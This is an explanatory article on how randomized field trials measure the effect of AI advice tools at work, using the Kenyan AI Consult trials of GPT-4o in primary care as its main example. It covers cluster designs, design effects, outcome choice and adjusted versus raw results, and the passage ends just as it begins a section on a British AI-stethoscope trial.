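# Randomized field trials of AI advice: what changes when people use the tool at work

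## What a randomized field trial adds to a test of accuracy

A randomized field trial of AI advice is an experiment in a working setting, such as a clinic, a hospital or a software company. Researchers randomly choose which people or sites get an AI tool, then compare outcomes between those with the tool and those without it. AI advice is any output of an AI system that a person may follow or ignore, such as an alert, a prediction, an answer or a suggested line of code. Most of the vocabulary for these trials comes from medicine, which has a long tradition of randomized trials.

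Developers usually start with a test that costs less than a field trial. They run the system on stored cases or test questions with known answers and count how often it is right. The share it gets right is its offline accuracy, and nobody acts on the system's output during the test. A field trial takes a tool that is right on stored cases and measures what changes when people work with it.

### What offline accuracy leaves out

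Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag; the rest are false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be high even when sensitivity or specificity is low. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a condition that appears in 5% of clinical notes, where a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

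If 5% of patients have the condition, a useful tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 45 of the 50 patients who have it in a group of 1,000, along with 95 of the 950 who don't. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which is lower than the useless model's, and a clinician who responds to its alerts gets about two false alarms for every true one. A test on stored cases can't show whether that clinician will still be reading the alerts in the third week.

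A tool that correctly flags 45 of 50 patients with a condition doesn't necessarily help 45 patients. Suppose clinicians without the tool already spot 40 of the 50, and the tool's 45 include all of those 40. The tool can then help at most five more patients, and only if somebody sees the alert in time, believes it and has a treatment that works. Measuring the tool's benefit requires a comparison with usual practice, which a sensitivity figure doesn't provide.

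Vignette tests come somewhat closer to practice. The tester writes a short patient history, or takes one from a published case report, gives it to a model or a doctor, and scores the answer against a key. Some of these tests include a user, as when researchers give a chatbot to half of a group of doctors and compare their diagnoses with those of the other half. Vignette tests mainly leave out the work of asking the patient the right questions, dropping the irrelevant answers and putting the rest in order, which someone has already done. The doctor also has no patients waiting and no record system to click through.

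McKinney and colleagues also recommend testing on consecutive cases instead of textbook ones, because real patients often have ambiguous symptoms. They warn that a stored record can reveal the answer. For example, a test of a sepsis detector is too easy if the record already shows antibiotics. They also doubt that multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams can show that a tool is ready for the clinic, because these questions mostly test recall at a single moment, while care involves many steps.

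Silent deployment comes between testing on stored cases and a field trial. The hospital runs the tool on live patients but shows the output to nobody. This shows whether the tool works on current, messy data. McKinney and colleagues describe a sequence of evidence that runs from stored cases through silent deployment to randomized comparison with routine care, and people act on the advice only in the last stage.

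### Why chance assignment permits a causal claim

Without randomization, a hospital can misjudge a tool's effect. It might compare the doctors who use the tool with those who don't, which is called an as-used comparison. Because doctors choose whether to use the tool, those who do may be less busy or more careful than their colleagues, and their patients might have done better anyway. If the hospital instead compares this year with last year, it may credit the tool with improvements caused by a new drug, a mild flu season and better staffing. A change in the outcome that would have happened without the tool is called a time trend.

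Random assignment ensures that who gets the tool doesn't depend on anything else about them. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to the checklist for reports of randomized trials that many medical journals endorse. The main advantage, they write, is that chance removes selection bias, balancing the arms of the trial on traits that researchers measured and on those nobody thought to measure. Random assignment also lets researchers use probability theory to calculate how often a difference as large as the observed one would turn up if the tool did nothing. If that would happen very rarely, the assignment is the only systematic difference left to explain the result.

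Random assignment balances the groups on average, but any single assignment can leave them uneven. Hopewell and colleagues trust simple randomization in trials of several hundred participants. For trials of fewer than about 200, they suggest restricting the randomization, for instance by assigning participants separately within each hospital so that each hospital contributes equally to both arms.

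Whoever enrols patients must also not know which arm comes next, or they may steer sicker patients toward the arm they favour. Hopewell and colleagues note that trials with poor or unclear concealment of the next assignment have reported larger effects than trials with good concealment. This suggests that steering does happen. Blinding, or keeping people from knowing which arm a patient is in, is harder with AI advice because clinicians can see whether an alert came up on the screen. Researchers can still keep the arm secret from whoever judges the outcome, though this hardly matters when the outcome is death from any cause.

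A randomized field trial measures the effect of offering a particular tool to particular users in their workflow, compared with what they would otherwise have done. Offline accuracy tests don't measure this effect. But the trial's result combines the tool's accuracy, the users' response to its advice, and the benefit of the actions they take. If the trial finds no difference, researchers still need accuracy tests and usage logs to find out whether the tool was wrong, the users ignored it, or the right action did no good.

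### By person or task, by cluster, by stepped wedge

In the simplest design, a computer randomly assigns each person or task, such as a patient or a job on a programmer's list, to an arm of the trial. Each assignment counts as a separate piece of evidence, so this design needs the fewest participants.

A cluster randomized trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician, practice or hospital. A trial that randomly assigns doctors is a cluster trial if researchers measure the outcome in patients, for example by counting deaths, because each doctor's patients form a cluster. If researchers test the doctors themselves, the trial is individually randomized.

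Some tools can only be assigned to whole groups. A change to a hospital's electronic record system, for example, reaches everyone who logs in. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) treats delivery to a whole group as the clearest reason for assigning groups. Tools that teach their users raise a subtler problem called contamination, in which the control arm uses the tool or something learned from it. Suppose an alert appears for half of a doctor's patients and reminds the doctor to check kidney function before prescribing a certain drug. After a few dozen alerts, the doctor checks every time, including for patients in the control arm. The two arms become more alike, and the trial understates the tool's effect. Assigning each doctor to a single arm keeps what the doctor learns in that arm. The doctor may still share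 it with a colleague in the other arm, which is an argument for assigning whole practices or hospitals.

Many trial methodologists would disagree. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* presumes that individual assignment is better and asks trialists to justify anything else. *Cluster randomized trials of individual-level interventions were at high risk of bias* goes further, saying that fear of contamination is unlikely to justify cluster assignment where individual assignment is feasible. The worry is about recruitment. Once the staff of a practice know that they have the new tool, they may invite different patients into the study than the staff of a control practice do, and the arms then differ for reasons other than chance. Hemming and Taljaard note that contamination biases a result toward no effect, whereas biased recruitment can bias it in either direction.

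This objection applies fully when staff recruit patients by hand or when the study counts only patients the tool has flagged. It is weaker when researchers include every patient in the routine record, because staff then do not choose who takes part.

A stepped-wedge trial is a cluster trial in which every group starts without the tool and receives it at a randomly chosen time. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw, 2019) illustrates the design with a Canadian study that did not involve AI. Receptionists in six family practices checked whether patients had registered as organ donors, and offered the unregistered ones a pamphlet and a tablet computer for signing up. All six practices began with usual care, then switched to the new procedure one at a time, every two weeks, in random order.

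| Practice, in order of the draw | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–8 | Weeks 9–10 | Weeks 11–12 | Weeks 13–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | usual | **new** | **new** | **new** | **new** | **new** | **new** |
| 2 | usual | usual | **new** | **new** | **new** | **new** | **new** |
| 3 | usual | usual | usual | **new** | **new** | **new** | **new** |
| 4 | usual | usual | usual | usual | **new** | **new** | **new** |
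| 5 | usual | usual | usual | usual | usual | **new** | **new** |
| 6 | usual | usual | usual | usual | usual | usual | **new** |

With about 250 visits expected in each cell, the plan came to 10,500 visits, half of them under each condition. The stepped wedge design is practical because every site eventually gets the tool, which helps persuade sites to join, and because a health system that can only install software at one site at a time loses nothing by randomizing the order. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* accepts the design on those grounds when the main aim is to introduce something useful and a phased start is inevitable. If the main aim is to measure the effect, delaying the tool at some sites requires genuine doubt about whether it works.

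In the table, the "new" cells are mostly on the right, so visits under the new routine fall on average more than five weeks later than visits under the old one, and any trend over time gets mixed up with the effect of the routine. Analysts can compare practices with one another within a single column, which keeps the protection of randomization, or compare each practice with its own past, which does not. In practice they fit a statistical model that allows for calendar time. Hemming and Taljaard also caution that stepped-wedge designs may assume an effect that arrives at once and then stays constant. That assumption is doubtful for AI advice, since users may need weeks to learn a tool and may later tire of it.

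### Why 9,000 patients can count as 6,000

Patients of one clinic resemble each other because they live in the same district and see the same staff. A tenth patient from that clinic therefore gives researchers less new information than a first patient from another clinic, so a cluster trial, which assigns whole clinics, needs more patients than a trial that assigns individuals.

The measure of resemblance is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between groups. Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, give it as

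ICC = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w)

where σ²_b is the variance between groups and σ²_w the variance within them. At 0, membership of a group makes no difference. At 1, all members of a group have the same outcome, and a hundred patients from one clinic are worth one.

The design effect, DE, is the factor by which assigning groups raises the sample a trial needs:

DE = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of patients per cluster. The formula follows from the variance of an average. With m independent patients, each with variance σ², the average has variance σ²/m. If every pair of patients also shares a correlation equal to the ICC, the m(m − 1) pairs add their covariances, and the variance becomes (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]. The bracket is the design effect.

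In a trial with 100 clusters of 90 patients each and an ICC of 0.0056, DE = 1 + 89 × 0.0056, or about 1.5, so the 9,000 patients provide as much information as about 6,000 independent ones. Even this small ICC reduces the effective sample size by a third, because the formula multiplies it by 89.

Adding clusters helps more than enlarging them. If the researchers double each cluster to 180 patients, DE rises to about 2, and 18,000 patients count as about 9,000. If they keep clusters of 90 and recruit 200 of them, the same 18,000 count as about 12,000. Hemming and Taljaard therefore advise adding clusters before adding patients, and assigning at the lowest level that contamination allows. Assigning wards instead of hospitals, for example, gives more clusters because a hospital has many wards. They set the bare minimum at eight clusters, four per arm. Eight clusters can be split into two arms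 of four in 70 ways, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided probability of 2 in 70, or about 0.03, by chance alone. With three clusters per arm, there are only 20 ways, so that probability cannot fall below 0.10. Actual trials are often not far above the minimum. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* cites a review of 300 such trials with a median of 21 clusters, few enough for the arms to differ noticeably by chance.

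The ICC depends on the outcome as well as the place. Tishkovskaya and colleagues collected 34 estimates from 16 trials, mostly in stroke care, ranging from 0 to 0.40. One of the trials, in Australia, had 1,696 patients in 19 stroke units, about 89 per unit. The ICC for death or dependency after 90 days was 0.018, so by the formula those patients count as roughly 650 independent patients. The ICC for whether staff tested the patient's swallowing within 24 hours was 0.156, which reduces the number to roughly 115. Prompt testing is probably a habit of the ward, while survival depends more on the patient's stroke. Trials of AI advice often measure habits of this kind.

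The same arithmetic supports the best argument against cluster assignment. If a fraction c of control patients receives the full benefit of the tool through contamination, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − c) of its true size, and the sample needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². At 18% contamination, that factor is also about 1.5. A trialist who expects less contamination than this could assign patients individually and still need fewer of them than the cluster trial in the example. Hemming and Taljaard note that this is often the case, and that researchers who can measure contamination accurately can correct for it. Researchers can count doses of a pill, but they have no comparable record of what a doctor remembers from last month's alerts, so tools that teach their users seem a fair exception to methodologists' general rule of assigning individuals.

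### How to read a result

An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. A doctor who was assigned the tool but never opened it still counts in the tool arm. Dropping that doctor would mean comparing doctors by whether they used the tool, which brings back the bias that random assignment removed. If half the doctors ignore a helpful tool, the measured benefit is roughly halved, which is also the benefit a hospital that bought the tool would get.

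A process outcome measures what the user did, such as the quality of a note or a prescription. A final outcome measures the result the work was meant to achieve, such as survival, recovery or a finished task. McKinney and colleagues describe a trade-off between outcomes that one can clearly attribute to the AI and outcomes with more clinical meaning, such as death. Deaths are difficult to use in a randomized trial largely because they are rare and the tool could have prevented only some of them, so a trial large enough to show better notes may be far too small to show fewer deaths.

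Trialists report ratios for outcomes that either happen or don't. Hopewell and colleagues reprint the results of a trial that compared early with delayed treatment in newborns. Of 1,344 babies in the early arm, 429 (31.9%) died or still needed oxygen at their expected date of birth, compared with 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) in the delayed arm. The risk ratio is 31.9% divided by 38.2%, or 0.84, which is a 16% reduction in risk. The odds ratio is the odds in the early arm (429 to 915) divided by the odds in the delayed arm (514 to 832), or 0.76. A reader who mistook the odds ratio for a risk ratio would think the treatment reduced the risk by 24%. The two ratios are close when the outcome is rare. The absolute difference was 6.3 percentage points, or about one fewer baby who died or still needed oxygen for every 16 treated early. Hopewell and colleagues say every report should give both relative and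 absolute figures, because doctors and lay people overestimate a benefit when they see only the relative one.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of effects compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. For the risk ratio above, the interval ran from 0.75 to 0.93. An interval from 0.7 to 1.1 would include 1, the value for no effect, but it would also be compatible with a large benefit, so it would not show that the tool is useless.

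### What trialists have to report

CONSORT applies to all randomized trials, and its extensions add guidance for particular designs. Under the 2004 cluster extension, *CONSORT statement*, trial reports should give the reason for assigning clusters, explain how both the sample size and the analysis allowed for clustering, and give the numbers of clusters and individuals from assignment to analysis. Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues updated the extension in *Consort 2010 statement* (2012). For stepped-wedge trials, Hemming and colleagues stress including a diagram of the schedule and stating whether and how the analysis adjusted for time. Authors should also disclose whether the people who recruited patients knew which condition the site was in, and whether the effect could have changed during the study.

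Trialists do not always meet these seemingly basic requests. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* covers 85 study reports, of which 71 gave a sample size calculation and only 59 accounted for the design effect.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, an extension of the CONSORT reporting guidelines for trials of AI. Liu and colleagues searched the main American trial registry in May 2019 and found 316 AI trials, seven of which had published results. They then put candidate reporting items to a panel of experts and kept the 14 that won at least 80% of the votes at a final meeting. Trial authors must state which version of the algorithm they used and whether it changed during the trial. They must also describe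 where the input data came from, what happened when the data were poor or missing, and how much expertise users needed.

The most telling item for field trials covers how people act on the system's output. If a system gives a probability that a skin lesion is cancer, the report should state the probability at which doctors were supposed to remove the lesion, and whether they followed that threshold. Under another item, the report should include an analysis of the system's errors or a reason for omitting it. Liu and colleagues argue that AI systems can fail in ways people do not foresee, and that the same mistake can recur wherever the system is used.

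They left out systems that keep learning while in use because health care lacked examples at the time. Trials of language models now face a related problem, since a developer may update a model halfway through a study. McKinney and colleagues recommend that evaluators lock the version. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a review of 65 AI trials, found that the median report met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, but the algorithm's version was among the items most consistently left out. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the tool on sale is the one tested in the trial.

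## A language model that checks clinicians' notes in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, see most of the patients and often have no senior doctor to ask. Since 2024 Penda has offered them AI Consult, a tool that sends the patient's record to a language model and returns comments on it. Researchers compared clinicians with and without the tool in two studies in 2025. They judged it mainly by clinicians' notes in the first study and by patients' outcomes in the second.

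### From typed note to traffic light

In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to ask for comments, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which has run automatically since January 2025. When a clinician moves on from a completed field of the electronic record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the system sends everything typed so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The accompanying prompt summarizes local guidelines and gives examples of serious and minor gaps. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

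A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change the plan. Early in testing, red alerts came up too often for missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold to keep clinicians from ignoring them.

GPT-4o works only from the record, so it can detect a missing temperature but not a wheeze that the clinician heard and didn't write down.

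### Errors counted in the notes

Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025. It chose them at random within each of 15 clinics, because the clinics serve different populations. Some clinicians left before the trial started, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. For the control group, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579.

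OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis, selected 108 physicians to read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians knew nothing about the tool or the study. They scored each visit on five-point scales, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From 1 March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors in history-taking and examination.

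Those figures describe the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it. During the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, with an interval that included zero. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against colleagues in resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended on a red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. There was no such fall among control clinicians, for whom the tool ran silently.

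Physicians judged the care from the clinicians' notes, so the results may overstate how much the tool improved care if it also improved the notes. Suppose a clinician always tells parents when to bring a feverish child back but seldom writes it down. If an alert prompts the clinician to record that advice, the physician rating the visit counts one fewer error, even though the parents heard the same advice. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the visits instead of physicians, the reduction in treatment errors rose to 19% and 22%. They suggest that the larger reduction may reflect Goodhart's law (a measure loses its value once people work towards it), because a language model had already checked the same notes.

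Better record-keeping probably doesn't explain the whole result. The physicians also saw fewer wrong medicines in the tool group, and a prescription is an order as well as a record. But many of the errors they counted can't have mattered much to patients in the short run. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool averted one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies that physicians saw a treatment error in about 57% of control visits. Yet when patients were called eight days after the visit, only 4.3% of the control group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of the tool group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

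A Nigerian study gives more direct evidence that reviewers of notes can disagree with doctors who meet the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers in two clinics wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient and rated both versions without knowing which was which. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was less than one percentage point lower.

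Academic physicians who had never met the patients also rated the plans for 59 of them from the records. They judged that 63% of the original plans contained errors, and the share was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had met those 59 patients saw a drop of less than 4 points, which may be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues had picked the 59 for their high or changing harm ratings, so these figures don't apply to all patients. Much of the disagreement seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics may have been right to value its treatment more highly. Still, because two groups of doctors can differ this much about the same plans, a 13% reduction in errors judged from notes doesn't show whether patients did better.

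### The trial that followed up patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied that question in a cluster randomized trial at all 16 clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same record system without it. They randomized officers rather than patients to limit contamination. From 22 April to 16 July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and counted each in the arm of the officer who saw them.

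The officers knew whether they had the tool, but the patients and the research assistants who phoned them on days 3 and 14 did not. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event. Safety events ranged from an inappropriate prescription or missed diagnosis to death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event from a summary that left out the patient's trial arm and the tool's output, and a third decided when they disagreed. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary that the trial's sponsor published that March, already listed return visits for unresolved problems and emergency care as the main target, so the researchers didn't choose this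 outcome after seeing the data.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). The odds ratio, adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial didn't show that the tool reduces treatment failure. Fourteen patients in the tool arm and 17 in the control arm died or went to hospital.

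The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the note. These ratings have the same weakness as those in the first study. Agweyu and colleagues also looked at specific decisions, which showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 42% in the tool arm and 46% in the control arm received the proper treatment, which could mean withholding antibiotics. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, and those without it in 5.5%. Both differences could be due to chance, and the fever group had only 315 patients. But if treatment plans had become much better in general, one would expect at least some of these measures to be better with the tool.

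Spending on antibiotics was lower with the tool, by an adjusted US$0.15 per patient, while GPT-4o cost US$0.04 per patient. The rate of antibiotic prescribing for fever hardly changed, so Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper drugs. They made the spending comparison after the trial, alongside several other categories of medicine, and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. The US$0.04 excludes the cost of building and running the system around the model.

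The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. In the first study, the tool reduced errors most after Penda had begun its coaching. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, so their result may be closer to the first study's result in its opening month.

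Even when most of the tool's advice is sound, the rest can still cause harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), much the same team, reported an earlier review of the tool's 2024 version. They found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 records, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first draft contained a risk that was fully gone from the final version.

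### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures with the tool, which was not statistically significant. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from the University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, gave failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. These figures describe the same result before and after adjustment. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the tool, while the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to the 23% decrease.

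The arms were nearly equal in total but very uneven within clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Zimmerman, the largest clinic, 1,088 and 401. Giving both arms the same mix of clinics would require moving about 38% of the patients in one arm to other clinics. Penda had avoided much of this imbalance in the first study by randomizing separately within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomizing officers in blocks of four, six or eight, which balances the totals, but they don't mention doing this separately for each clinic.

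The result of a comparison can reverse if some clinics have sicker patients than others. The table below uses invented numbers for two clinics, and the tool reduces failures by a quarter at each.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 60 of 1,500 (4%) | 87 of 2,900 (3%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) |
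| Both clinics | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) | 99 of 4,500 (2.2%) |

The tool arm does worse overall because most of its patients went to clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients mainly with others at the same clinic would reveal the benefit.

Differences between officers can have a similar effect. The raw rate counts every patient equally, so one officer with many patients and many failures can raise the whole arm's rate. The statistical model that Agweyu and colleagues used gives each clinic and each officer its own failure rate, so it attributes part of such an officer's failures to the officer rather than to the tool.

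The adjusted estimate deserves more trust, since the raw comparison ignores differences between clinics and between officers. It was also the researchers' main analysis, not one added after a disappointing raw count. But the adjustment had to estimate how 16 clinics and 103 officers differed from only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer. For it to move the estimate from 1.08 to 0.77, the clinics or officers that supplied most of the tool arm's patients must have had much higher failure rates than the others for reasons unrelated to the tool. In the invented example, one clinic has four times the failure rate of the other. The trial's main tables give patients by clinic and arm but not failures, so a reader can't check whether the real differences were that large.

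Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model pulls every clinic's estimate towards the common average, and the estimate for a clinic with only a handful of failures mostly reflects that average. Overall, the trial's results seem to lean towards a modest benefit, but this depends on the adjustment.

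### Patients left out, and controls who had seen the tool

The main analysis included 9,347 of the 10,591 eligible patients who agreed to take part. The largest group left out, 570 patients, had seen officers who hadn't consented to the study, a reason that probably has little to do with the tool.

Another 306 patients had seen officers from both arms, and 254 had seen more than one officer from the same arm. According to the paper's methods section, patients with mixed care stayed in the intention-to-treat analysis, but the flow diagram shows them excluded beforehand, and the totals match the diagram. Some of these patients had seen a second officer because of a shift change, but others had come in for a follow-up review. Patients who aren't getting better are more likely to need a review, so excluding this group may have removed treatment failures. The per-protocol analysis, meant to include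 only patients whose care followed the plan, gave the same odds ratio of 0.77, but it is hardly an independent check because it differs from the main analysis by just 33 control patients.

Research assistants lost touch with 61 patients in the tool arm and 29 in the control arm. If treatment had failed for a third of them, there would be about 20 more failures in the tool arm and about 10 more in the control arm. This would shift the result against the tool but wouldn't overturn it.

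A configuration error in the record system temporarily gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult, which led to 45 recorded violations. Even if 45 control patients got the tool's full benefit, they would make up only 1% of the control group, and this contamination would shrink any difference between the groups by about 1%.

Agweyu and colleagues mention informal exchange between colleagues as a source of contamination, but they don't mention earlier use of the tool, which probably contaminated the control arm more. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, where 57 clinicians had spent up to 11 weeks with AI Consult. If the new randomization ignored this, about half of those who stayed on would have been assigned to the control arm. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned from the tool, with the share of their visits in which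 the first check produced a red alert falling from 45% to 35%. Clinicians who kept those habits would make the control arm look better than one whose clinicians had never used the tool.

They also identify the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April. Either the version changed during the trial or the date is wrong.

### How many patients a rare outcome needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The usual formula for the number of patients per arm, before any allowance for clusters, is

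n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two arms. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 2% against 1%, the square bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and dividing by 0.01² gives 295. Multiplied by 7.84, that comes to about 2,300 patients per arm.

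The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5, which raises the required sample to about 3,500 patients per arm, or 7,000 in all. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients brings the total to roughly 7,700. Their target of 9,000 was more than enough to detect the effect they had in mind.

But a tool that comments on notes would have to be remarkably good to prevent half of all treatment failures. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, the bracket is 0.0373 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so the formula gives about 73,000 patients per arm, or 110,000 with the design effect. This difference is a fifth as large as a fall from 2% to 1%, so the sample has to be 25 times as large, and slightly larger still because failures are more common at 1.8% than at 1%.

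Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. With the same formula and design effect, a trial of that size could detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.75%. If the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, as the adjusted estimate suggests, about 40,000 patients would be enough.

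The result was imprecise because the trial was planned for a larger effect than the one observed. Agweyu and colleagues give this explanation, but they also partly blame an event rate "lower than anticipated", which doesn't fit their plan. They assumed a rate of 2% in the control arm, and the actual rate was 2.0%. If the tool had halved failures, as the plan assumed, 9,000 patients would have had about 135 failures, fewer than the 196 the trial recorded.

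The trial was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, an odds ratio of about 0.5. The adjusted analysis rules out an effect that large, since its interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08. A reduction of a quarter remains possible, as does no effect, but the tool is unlikely to have raised the odds of failure by more than 8%. That upper limit also depends on the statistical model. With a design effect of 1.5, the raw counts would give an interval from about 0.76 to 1.53.

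The trial also cannot establish whether the tool causes rare harms. The interval for the odds ratio of death or hospitalization ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so it includes a near doubling of the odds. The panel attributed none of the serious events to the tool, which is somewhat reassuring, but a panel can recognize bad advice more easily than a good decision that the tool discouraged.

### Choosing a primary outcome for a tool that comments on everything

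The trial used treatment failure as a compromise outcome that applied to every patient. A blood pressure drug has an obvious outcome to measure, but AI Consult comments on coughs, rashes, malaria tests and pregnancies, so tracking any one disease would capture only a small part of what it does. Death also applies to every patient, but it was much rarer than treatment failure, with six deaths during the trial.

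Most failures may have causes the tool cannot affect. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, said in the University of Birmingham press release that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves, so better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. If a fifth of failures come from mistakes the tool can catch, and officers correct half of those mistakes when alerted, failures would fall by a tenth, from 2.0% to 1.8%. The trial would then need 110,000 patients per arm to detect the difference.

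Fourteen days is also too short to show the benefit of some of the tool's most valuable catches. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool flagged his raised heart rate, Njeri listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. If she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home, he might well have recovered from the cold within two weeks and counted as a success. A patient whose high blood pressure or diabetes was overlooked could also count as a success.

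Counting return visits can even make good care look worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a patient who expected an antibiotic and didn't get one could plausibly try another clinic. A tool that reduces needless antibiotic prescriptions might therefore increase the number of patients who come back dissatisfied.

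Researchers could instead measure decisions that don't depend on how well the clinician writes, such as whether a patient with a negative malaria test still received malaria drugs. This needs fewer patients if the decision is common, but it covers only the conditions researchers thought of in advance, and someone still has to show that the decision matters for health.

Another option is to study only visits that would trigger a red alert. If the tool's whole benefit fell in these visits, which make up 40% of the total, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points overall would be 0.5 points among them. With the same 2% failure rate and design effect, a trial would need about 16,000 such visits per arm, drawn from about 40,000 visits per arm instead of 110,000. Researchers could find the matching control visits by running the tool silently, as Penda did in the first study. But clinicians with the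 tool learn to avoid red alerts, so after a few weeks the flagged visits in the two arms are no longer comparable. Researchers could avoid this by selecting visits using facts that the clinician's learning can't change, such as the patient's age and temperature on arrival, though this would identify the relevant visits less precisely.

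## An AI stethoscope in British general practices

In Nairobi, AI Consult commented on clinicians' notes whether or not they asked for advice. In TRICORDER, a trial in British general practices, clinicians had to choose to use an AI stethoscope, and they did so for fewer than 2% of their registered patients. Practices with the device diagnosed no more heart failure than practices without it, but patients examined with it were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as patients in a comparison group.

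### Three algorithms in a stethoscope

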